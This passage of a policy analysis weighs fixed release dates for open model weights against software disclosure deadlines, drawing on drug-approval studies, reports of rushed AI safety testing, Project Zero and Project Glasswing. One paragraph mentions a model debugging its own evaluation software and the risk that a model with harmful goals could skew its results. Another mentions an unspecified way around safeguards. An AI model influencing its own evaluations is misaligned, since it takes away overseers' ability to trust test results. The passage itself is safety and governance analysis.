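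Studies comparing drugs approved before and after the 1992 law have reached different results. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* reports more warnings and withdrawals in the later period but does not establish why. The law also brought in money for staff, and the FDA's drug centre more than doubled in size between 1981 and 2005. More reviewers may have improved the average review while deadlines made last-minute reviews worse. A before-and-after comparison would not separate the two effects.

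Cohen and colleagues studied deadlines that no law imposes. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.64% of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. The researchers knew of no regulator with a formal target for the calendar year. They think officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays and approved drugs sooner than they otherwise would have.

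Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported side effects than comparable drugs, in both the American and the European data. The American estimate is less certain after adjusting for disease and year. Drugs that more people take also tend to get more reports, but adjusting for a drug's popularity in the United States did not change the result. December's drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time risky applications for the end of the year. December's drugs had more reported side effects in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until that month. This makes it more likely that the rush itself does harm, rather than last-minute approvals going wrong only because the drugs are harder to judge.

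More side effects do not prove that a faster review was a mistake. Cohen and colleagues point out that patients also gain from getting a useful drug sooner, and that regulators may be too cautious the rest of the time. To reduce the damage from rushed decisions, the researchers suggest a "holding tank" in which officials would re-examine drugs approved in busy periods before companies could sell them.

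On balance, the drug studies make it likely that some reviewers do worse work as a deadline approaches, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. There are reasons to expect a more serious problem with a fixed release date. The FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting an application and asking the company for more work, but a developer that has promised to release weights on a certain day can keep that promise only by releasing them. If safety problems emerge later, the FDA can add a warning or withdraw the drug. HealthDay puts the median time from approval to the first such event at 4.2 years, and by then people could have copied a model's weights many thousands of times.

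Unlike the FDA, a developer can set its own deadline, so it can leave enough time for testing.

### Reports of shortened AI testing

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. According to the newspaper's sources, staff received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

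The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, when it had previously allowed months. The article was based on eight people familiar with the company's testing. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which was about to launch, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

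OpenAI had promised to retrain its models on specialist material, such as data on viruses, to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. The newspaper reported that the company had done this only to a limited extent, and with an older, weaker model. It also reported that some tests had used an earlier version of a model than the one OpenAI released.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It said the versions it tested were essentially identical to those it released. It also pointed out that there was no agreed standard method for tests that involve retraining, and said it was confident in its own approach.

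Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter testing, because a computer can now run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. A few days of testing in 2025 could therefore cover more than the same number of days in 2023. But models had also become more capable, which gave testers more to check. OpenAI's critics spoke anonymously, and neither side published a record of which tests the company had dropped or shortened.

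Newer evidence comes from testers and developers themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can act autonomously, published its assessment of o3 shortly after the Financial Times article. It cautioned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use this opportunity to influence its results.

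All these cases involve hosted models, and they reflect commercial pressure to launch soon, not a public promise to release by a certain day. Nobody has shown that the shorter tests missed a danger that longer ones would have caught. But the reports give reason to doubt that a developer with a launch date will always finish testing first.

### Which tests suffer first

A tight schedule is most likely to harm tests in which people have to learn from one result before they can plan the next step. Automated tests are less exposed, because a developer can put thousands of standard questions to a model and score the answers overnight.

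**Elicitation** means finding out the most a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task at first may succeed with a better prompt, suitable tools or more attempts. Testers have to study why it failed, change something and try again. If they stop early, they may mistake the limits of their setup for those of the model.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model can complete a dangerous task on 2% of its tries, testers have an 18% chance of seeing at least one success in ten tries and an 87% chance in a hundred. Even if a model failed 300 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 1%, which may be enough for an attacker who can run it all day. Automation makes extra attempts easy to run, but repeating a badly designed test will keep producing the wrong answer.

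**Adversarial fine-tuning** takes longer because the developer has to collect examples of the dangerous skill, retrain the model on them and then repeat the capability tests. A first attempt may fail because the examples were poor or the training damaged other abilities, so the team may need several rounds. A hurried developer can take shortcuts, such as removing the model's refusals without trying to teach it new skills, or retraining an older model and assuming that the new one would behave the same way.

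If the schedule leaves time only for prompting the original model, evaluators won't test a retrained version, which attackers would be most likely to use once the weights are public.

**Outside red-teaming** brings in people who do not share the developer's assumptions. They may know more about a subject such as weapons or suicide prevention, and their promotions do not depend on the launch. But they need time to get access, learn how the model behaves and investigate unexpected behavior. If they have only a few days, they are likely to repeat familiar tests, many of which the developer has already run. The eleven days between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights allowed outsiders only a hurried assessment.

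More staff and computers can shorten some of this work, but several steps have to happen in order. Outsiders cannot fully test a model that is still changing. Once they find a problem and the developer fixes it, testers have to check that the fix works and has not caused new trouble. If testing fills the whole schedule, the team has no time to act on what it finds. If an outside tester reports a serious problem the day before a fixed release date, the developer can describe the danger in the model's documentation but cannot repair and retest the model without missing the date.

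## Does a fixed waiting period give defenders useful time?

Some people argue that a fixed lag is useful even if it doesn't improve a developer's testing, because the rest of the world can prepare for the release of a model's weights while the model is available only as a hosted service. Software security has tried similar waiting periods. Tests of open-weight models also show roughly how soon a rival's release would cut such a period short.

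### Thirty days to install a patch

Under its 90+30 policy, Project Zero waited 30 days after a patch before publishing the details, purely for the benefit of users. In its example, a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77.

The 2020 trial had combined the time for writing a patch with the time for installing it, and Willis concluded that vendors had not clearly understood how much of the 90 days was meant for installation. From 2021, the policy allowed 90 days for writing a patch and a separate 30 days for installing it, so a slow vendor no longer reduced the time its users had to install the patch. Willis expected to shorten both periods gradually and thought 84 days plus 28 was likely for 2022. Project Zero never made that cut, and the 90+30 policy lasted until November 2026.

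The 30 days began when the vendor released the patch, but users often could not install it yet. For example, a phone chip maker sends a corrected driver to phone makers, and each has to build it into its own software. In 2025 Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap" and argued that a flaw isn't fixed for users until they have installed the update.

The Reporting Transparency trial was meant to get fixes to users sooner. Project Zero names the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, so that companies that depend on the product know to ask for the fix. Outsiders can also measure how long a fix takes to reach users, or notice that it never arrives. Willis accepted that the announcements would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products nobody else builds on, but said these vendors were now a minority. The team promised to share its findings but has not yet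 published figures showing that fixes reach devices sooner.

### Why Project Zero dropped the 30 days

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero ended its installation period, the month after a patch when it kept the flaw's written details private. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, and Silvanovich (2026) explained in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI models have made this much faster. The team now assumes, as a rough approximation, that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is out. If so, keeping the details private for another month protects hardly anyone and may make users think they can wait to install the patch.

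In open-source software, clues to a vulnerability can appear in public before the patch is released. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these clues into working exploits. In Schoen's browser figures, fixes sat in public code for an average of 37 days before users received them, which suggests how much time attackers have.

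Project Zero now publishes vulnerability details a fixed number of days after reporting the flaw to the vendor, regardless of when the patch comes out. The time users have between the patch and publication therefore depends on how fast the vendor works, and the planned cuts to the deadline will shorten it.

| Patch released on | 90+30 | 90 days (now) | 60 days (from February 2027) | 30 days (from January 2028) |
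|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 days | 70 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Day 47 | 30 days | 43 days | 13 days | None: publication comes 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | 30 days | 7 days | None: publication comes 23 days before the patch | None: publication comes 53 days before the patch |

Vendors needed an average of 61 days in 2019–2021. At that pace, the present 90-day limit leaves users 29 days. Users will lose that time in February, when the limit drops to 60 days and a vendor that takes 61 days will be a day late.

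The policy also drops the 14-day grace period. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich wrote that negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable. The team is shortening the deadline in steps because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users to unpatched flaws. Some vendors might also decide they could never meet the new deadline and stop trying.

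Project Zero has not published measurements of how quickly attackers now exploit patches, so its change of policy rests on the team's judgement. Silvanovich still sees some short-term benefit in keeping an unpatched flaw secret, though less than before, so the change is not evidence that waiting is useless before a fix exists.

A delay before publishing weights is more like the period of secrecy before a patch reveals a software flaw, because hosting a model does not reveal its weights. But rivals can copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic now screens for distillation, partly because the copies could be released without safeguards.

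### Project Glasswing's head start

The largest test of early access for defenders began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The recipients included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and expected other developers' models to reach that level soon.

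The model found some very old flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. Another flaw was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. Both flaws had been patched by the time of the announcement.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The first partners therefore had a nine-week head start, while the new ones had at most a week.

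Anthropic's condition for general release was that its safeguards had to be strong enough, so it did not wait for the patching to finish. On 2 June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards. On 9 June it declared its own ready in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When a user asked Fable 5 for help with hacking, a weaker model answered instead. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model without those restrictions.

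This kept the partners ahead of ordinary users even after the general release. Publishing the weights would have ended their advantage immediately, because anyone could then have run the model without the filters. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could also switch it off three days later, when it received the US export-control order. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards, though it considered the method minor.

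### How much got patched

Companies that repaired their own software made quick use of the time. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. This is the best evidence that early access gave defenders something they would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the partners had together found over 10,000 serious flaws, but not how many they had fixed. *Glasswing* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick, points out that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch quietly.

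Open-source projects fell behind on patching. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severity levels, there were 97 patches for 1,596 reports, according to dashboard text preserved by the security site Openwall (2026). Anthropic explained that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

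The security writer Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that on the day Fable 5 came out, the company's public record listed only 27 fixed flaws, the same number as when the record launched almost three weeks earlier.

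By 2 November, the count had reached 629 patches for 5,087 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. KIberblick traced the difference to two counts that Anthropic keeps. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, and the ledger marks 217 of these as fixed. The higher figure is the better measure of patching, though Anthropic warns that it doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

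Even the higher figure shows a growing backlog. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched about three of the reported flaws a day, while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and some patches go unnoticed. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw offers little reassurance, because it includes only flaws that have already been patched.

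The reports create work for maintainers, including those of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanning service. The project rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Because it receives so many reports from all sources, curl has since stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asks people to post them publicly, according to KIberblick, so those flaws no longer have a waiting period.

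More time helps most when the people with early access own the code and have staff to fix it. Anthropic reported that businesses using another of its tools had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, with a model already publicly available. Volunteers were slower because each report had to go through disclosure and review. A longer wait gives volunteers more time, but they also need more people or reports that are easier to check.

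It is harder to tell whether the head start prevented attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. Defenders may have patched the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them.

### How soon open models catch up

A waiting period loses much of its value once someone else publishes an equally capable model. In July 2026, UK AISI used two kinds of test to estimate how long it takes for a model with equal hacking ability to be published, and arrived at four to seven months.

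For the lower figure, UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how it operates without its source code. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to eight that need an expert with at least ten years' experience. UK AISI then matched each open-weight model with closed models that had similar success rates, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

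The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, so the four-to-seven-month estimate describes the best open-weight model, not all of them.

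UK AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and the networks in them had no defenders. It also made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

In July, it was unclear whether open-weight models would catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large jump, but one had done so by the end of the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, and that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed roughly the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar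 gap using a different index, built by the research group Epoch AI.

### When a rival publishes first

A waiting period gives defenders time until the developer releases its weights or someone else releases a comparable open-weight model, whichever comes first. If a comparable model appears five months after the developer launches its hosted version, a three-month wait gives defenders three months, but a twelve-month wait gives them only five. Keeping the weights private for the other seven months adds little protection.

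UK AISI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, but many developers' closed models also trail the best ones. A company whose model is three months behind the leaders would have only one to four months before open-weight rivals caught up. A six-month waiting period for such a model would mostly delay its legitimate users.

The best open-weight developer can make more difference, because its releases help set the length of the gap. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, attackers could already download V4-Pro. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models about three months newer than the one V4-Pro matched. If Z.ai had waited, attackers would not have had that extra ability until another developer published an equally strong model. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 the following month, so the benefit might not have lasted long.

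Glasswing's first partners got access in April, about seven months before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. That was longer than most proposed waiting periods, yet as far as Anthropic knew, seven out of eight reported open-source flaws were still unpatched at the end of it. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class in six to twelve months, and at least one open-weight developer reached that level in hacking slightly sooner.

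Each stronger model also starts a new waiting period. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, tested with their hacking safeguards off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. If open-weight models stay as far behind as they are now, they could have that ability in the first half of 2027, while maintainers are still working through flaws that the 2026 models found. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. He wrote after a run of critical flaws in October had already strained the specialists who respond to attacks.

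### Dangers that patches cannot fix

Waiting is most useful when somebody can repair a specific weakness and deliver the repair to everyone affected. This is possible for much software, but not for old devices that no longer receive updates. Organisations can also protect themselves without a patch, such as by requiring a second proof of identity at login or closing off parts of a network. Many could do this within a few months if they knew a release was coming. But even careful preparation may not be enough, because the network that OpenAI's models broke into had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

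Defenders have much less to repair during a waiting period when the threat is biological misuse. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Without special training for the task, Mythos 5 outperformed models built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic planned to lift this restriction only for selected researchers.

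Publishing the weights would remove those safeguards, whether it happened on the first day or after six months. Governments could use the wait to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA or to stock up on medicines, but it would rarely be long enough to develop a new vaccine. It is also unclear how long the wait would really last, because UK AISI warns that its estimate for hacking does not cover other abilities.

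It is hard to say what defenders would do with the time to counter AI persuasion. Social networks could improve their detection of automated accounts, and a delay that lasted past an election might protect that one election. But there is no equivalent of a software update that makes people harder to manipulate, and after six months most of them would be about as easy to persuade as before.

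## Do the incentives behind disclosure deadlines apply to model weights?

Economists have studied when a disclosure deadline works better than letting a software vendor decide when to patch. Vendors save money by patching later, but most model developers lose money when they test for longer, so the same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for model weights.

### The economics of a disclosure deadline

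The standard model comes from Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A coordinator such as CERT/CC, acting for society as a whole, tells a vendor about a flaw and announces that it will publish the details after T days. The vendor then chooses the day, τ, on which it releases a patch. In slightly simplified notation, their choices depend on:

- C(τ), the vendor's cost of producing a patch by day τ, which falls if the vendor takes longer, because rushed work is expensive
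- L(τ, T), the customers' expected losses from attacks, which grow with each day they wait for the patch and grow faster once the flaw is public
- λ, the share of those losses that the vendor bears itself, for example through lost sales

The vendor chooses τ to minimise

C(τ) + λL(τ, T)

The coordinator works out how the vendor would respond to each possible deadline, written τ*(T), and chooses T to minimise

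C(τ*(T)) + L(τ*(T), T)

The coordinator counts all customer losses, while the vendor counts only the share λ, so the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. The coordinator cannot order the vendor to patch sooner, but an earlier publication date increases customers' losses from a late patch, and the vendor bears part of those losses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that patching a flaw on day τ costs the vendor 10,000/τ. Customers lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret and 16 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of their losses.

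| Coordinator publishes | Vendor patches | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 50 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| After 30 days | Day 50 | 200 | 350 | 550 |
| After 100 days | Day 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Never | Day 200 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes 200 days to patch the flaw, twice as long as it should. If the flaw is published immediately, the vendor takes only 50 days, but attackers can read about the flaw the whole time customers are exposed to it. The best deadline is 100 days, and the vendor patches on the last day. Around then, spending one more day on the patch would save the vendor about 1. That extra day would cost it only 0.25 while the flaw is secret but 4 once it is public, so the vendor waits until the deadline and no longer.

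The 30-day deadline is worse than no deadline. The vendor misses it by 20 days because hurrying further would cost it more than its share of the losses. In the model, neither instant publication nor permanent secrecy is generally best, and a deadline that is much too short can do more harm than secrecy.

The best deadline depends heavily on what happens while the flaw is secret. If attackers found secret flaws on their own more often, and customers lost 4 a day instead of 1, the best deadline in the example would fall from 100 days to 50. This is essentially Anthropic's argument for shortening its deadlines. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that AI now weakens all three conditions under which private disclosure protects people: attackers don't already know the flaw, vendors can patch it before someone else finds it, and users can install the patch before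 attackers work out what it fixed.

Arora, Telang and Xu also let the vendor choose how good a patch to write, since more users install a good one. They found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. In another version of their model, some customers can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature. This gives the coordinator more leverage, so it sets a shorter deadline, which can hurt customers without a workaround.

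Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007) are more doubtful that the threat of publication makes vendors patch. In *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, they use "grace period" for the whole time a vendor has before publication, not for an extension. In their model, the best policy always leads a single vendor to release a patch, but not because of the threat. Sometimes the vendor will patch without a time limit, and setting one does not always make a reluctant vendor act. A vendor that expects a patch to cost more than its own share of the damage may let the deadline pass.

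Cavusoglu and colleagues found that when a flaw affects several vendors, even the best disclosure policy does not always get all of them to patch. When it does, the common grace period lies between those the coordinator would set for each vendor alone. An industry-wide lag for model weights would probably be a similar compromise, too short for some developers and too long for others. They also found that warning selected users before a patch exists does not necessarily make society better off, so giving some defenders early access to a model may not either.

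### The same calculation for weights

For weights, the decision is how many days to test before release. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after s days of testing a release would do 100·exp(−s/30) units of harm. Testing then halves the expected harm about every 21 days. Each day of delay also costs 1 unit, because people cannot yet use the weights. Society would want to minimise

s + 100·exp(−s/30)

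A developer that bears the whole cost of delay but only half of the harm would minimise

s + 50·exp(−s/30)

For both society and the developer, testing should stop when one more day would remove less than 1 unit of the harm each counts. This happens after 30·ln(100/30) ≈ 36 days for society and 30·ln(50/30) ≈ 15 days for the developer.

| Weights released | Remaining harm | Cost of delay | Total cost to society |
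|---|---|---|---|
| Day 11, forced by a date | 69 | 11 | 80 |
| Day 15, the developer's own choice | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Day 36, best for society | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Day 180, a developer that profits from waiting | Less than 1 | 180 | 180 |

The software vendor and this developer both ignore part of the harm they do to others. The vendor is too slow because taking longer saves it money, while the developer is too quick because taking longer loses it money.

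A fixed release date cannot correct this developer's mistake, because a developer that promises to release by day 36 can still release on day 15. Promising to release by day 11, the same gap Moonshot left between Kimi K3's hosted launch and the release of its weights, would make the developer stop testing even sooner than it wanted to and raise the total cost from about 75 to 80. Only a minimum testing period would move the release towards day 36.

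Suppose a different developer earns more while only it can host the model, and so would keep the weights private for 180 days. By then, release would do almost no harm, but users would have lost 180 days of benefits. A release date on day 36 would cut the combined loss from harm and delay from about 180 to 66. A release date can therefore speed up a slow developer, as a disclosure deadline does a slow vendor, but it doesn't stop a developer from releasing too early.

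Even a badly chosen date would help against this second developer. Releasing on day 11 would lead to a loss of about 80, less than half the loss from waiting 180 days. But if the model could do ten times as much harm, releasing on day 11 would lead to a loss of about 704, nearly four times the loss from waiting 180 days, and the best time to release would be around day 105. Someone who sets a date before anyone has tested the model does not know which of these cases applies.

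The example also assumes that the developer acts on its test results. Under an unconditional release date, the developer cannot do this if the only remedy is to withhold the weights.

Landolt and colleagues built a more detailed model of AI release on the same foundations. In their game, a laboratory gives defenders a new model some weeks before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write a working attack, or study the patch once it is out. Giving both sides a better model at the same time therefore helps defenders very little. In the simulation, attacks became about a quarter more frequent as the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview.

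In the researchers' analysis, giving defenders a head start reduced attacks. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best choice was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access if there were two flaws to fix, and 12 weeks if there was one. These lengths depend on an assumed penalty for delay and on estimates of each side's chance of success, which the researchers got by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert. The analysis also leaves out competing laboratories, whose own releases could cut the head start short.

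The finding that some head start is best is more reliable than the estimated number of weeks. It held in 80% to 95% of simulations with varied estimates, depending on which pair of models Landolt and colleagues compared. They also point out that the laboratory weighs its private cost of delay against the defenders' welfare, so the wait it chooses can be shorter than society would want. A regulator would have to lengthen that wait, whereas the coordinator in the disclosure model shortens the wait to push the vendor.

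### Hasty developers and stalling ones

Whether release dates are useful in practice depends on how many developers are rushing and how many are stalling. There are good reasons to expect rushing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many AI harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that delays a model for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

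Harm from open weights is especially hard to trace to a developer. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, often in several countries, so it is hard to decide who is responsible. In their starkest example, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The victims are not the developer's customers, so the developer loses little revenue when they are harmed.

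The invented example shows how easily a developer can lose its private reason to test. A developer that bore less than 30% of the harm would not test at all, and neither would one that bore half of it but lost 2 units a day to competitors instead of 1. Real developers do test, so the example leaves out some of their motives, such as fear of regulation and a sincere wish to avoid harm.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI products in general. In their model, a developer releases a product if the price users will pay covers the developer's own exposure to the harm, which is at most that of a single household. The socially optimal decision would account for the harm to every household. They also assume that developers are more optimistic about risks than everyone else, which widens the gap between the developer's decision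 and the socially optimal one.

In the model, making developers pay for the damage solves this if developers and regulators agree about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases anyway. A tax on expected harm fails because the regulator would have to adjust it to the developer's private beliefs, which the developer would have an incentive to misreport. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should either allow a release or first require a trial on a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release.

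Their main model assumes that the developer can withdraw the product after the first period. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period counts for nothing. Releasing the product as a trial then has no value, because there is no later decision for the results to inform. Publishing model weights is therefore a poor way to learn whether they should be published. A period of hosted access keeps that decision open, as long as the developer has not already promised a release date.

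There is also evidence that developers stall on open release. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. A 10-point lead on a 100-point benchmark was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. Habibi explains this as a choice between opening a model permanently and keeping it private for another period. Opening it lets outsiders improve the technology, and the company can then use those improvements in its own products. Keeping it private brings in immediate licensing income, which is larger when customers have no good free alternative.

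Commercial motives may not be the whole explanation, because a developer with a large lead also has better safety reasons to hold its model back. Still, Habibi's finding complicates the use of fixed dates to prevent stalling. Developers have the most to gain from withholding models that are furthest ahead of what people can already download, but releasing those models also tends to add the most marginal risk. Dates would be safest for models that resemble existing open ones, which developers have little reason to withhold.

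### Who sets the clock and who can enforce it

Someone who finds a software flaw sets the deadline for fixing it and can publish the details if the vendor misses that deadline. The vendor can complain, ask for more time or threaten to sue, but the finder already has the information and can release it alone. This is why Project Zero could set rules for companies far larger than itself.

A developer usually sets its own release date, and it alone holds the weights. If it misses the date, outsiders can't publish the weights themselves. An employee could leak them or a hacker could steal them, but governments are more likely to punish this than welcome it. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Chinese officials, in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), have suggested using the National Security Law to punish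 people who leak or steal AI technology.

Outsiders are not much better placed to enforce an evidence condition. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal activity to check a developer's claims about an open-weight release, because people who download the model can change both. Before release, only the developer can give auditors that access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that developers may also choose "friendly" assessors who share their views or depend on them for money.

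A government could take the finder's role under either rule. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that courts cannot enforce liability before a release and may struggle afterwards to establish who caused any harm, particularly if a criminal modified the model. Only regulation, such as a licensing system, can make a developer comply before it publishes the weights.

The proposals governments are hearing mostly concern when to prevent publication. Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, suggested three levels of control at a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026. Developers would register basic open models with the authorities. More advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers generally could not release the weights of the models that matter most to national security. According to Cheung and Wang, this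 was still under discussion among scholars and in state media in August and had not become law.

To use a deadline as Project Zero does, a state would have to order a company to publish its weights. The plan by Upadhyay and colleagues comes closest because it would fine laboratories that miss the deadline, but it covers only small imitations of the main model. Forcing a company to give away its most valuable product would meet far more resistance than publishing a description of a flaw. It would also make the government responsible for whatever people did with the model.

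### Publication as a penalty or a reward

A software vendor can avoid the penalty of publication by finishing the patch in time.

An AI developer can benefit from publishing its model's weights. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after the success of DeepSeek's R1. Cheung and Wang quote its director of product, Li Zixuan, as saying that a company can become "really famous" by opening a model while still earning money from its API. Li added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API unless it was open. A fixed release date gives such a company no reason to finish testing, because it benefits from the release either way.

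Moonshot may not need a date to make it publish either. It was plainly not trying to delay the release of Kimi K3's weights. Cheung and Wang count the release as a day early, while other reports put it on the promised day.

Other developers lose by publishing their weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has opened most of its Qwen models but sells access to Qwen 3 Max only through its API. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release all weights in January 2026, while managers cared more about API income. For companies like these, a binding release date would threaten something they value, as a disclosure deadline threatens a vendor. xAI may be another such company, since Grok 3 was still closed six months after Musk's pledge.

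Even then, a fixed release date puts pressure on the developer to publish rather than to test. A vendor facing a disclosure deadline responds by finishing the patch, which is what the finder wants. A developer that dislikes its release date cannot avoid it by testing faster or better, so it must either publish the weights or break its promise.

Habibi's theory suggests which companies fall into each group. Small firms have few products of their own that would benefit from outsiders' improvements, so they prefer to sell access. A dominant firm gains little from outside help compared with what its own staff can do. Firms in between are the most likely to publish. In the data, the largest technology companies were about 20% more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, all else equal. But Zhipu and Moonshot are much smaller and publish anyway, which suggests that the need to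 win customers' trust can outweigh the factors in Habibi's theory.

### Danger before publication and repairs after it

A software flaw is dangerous before anyone publishes it, because attackers may already be using it. In the disclosure example, customers lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret, and the case for a deadline depends on that loss. If they lost nothing during that time, the coordinator would do best never to publish and to let the vendor take as long as it liked.

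The dangers specific to open weights mostly begin with their release. Hosted models can do harm too, and someone could steal their weights, but publishing the weights protects no one from either danger. Project Zero can argue that delay leaves people exposed to attack, while supporters of a release date have to argue mainly that delay deprives people of something useful. That can be a good argument, but it is weakest for the most dangerous models.

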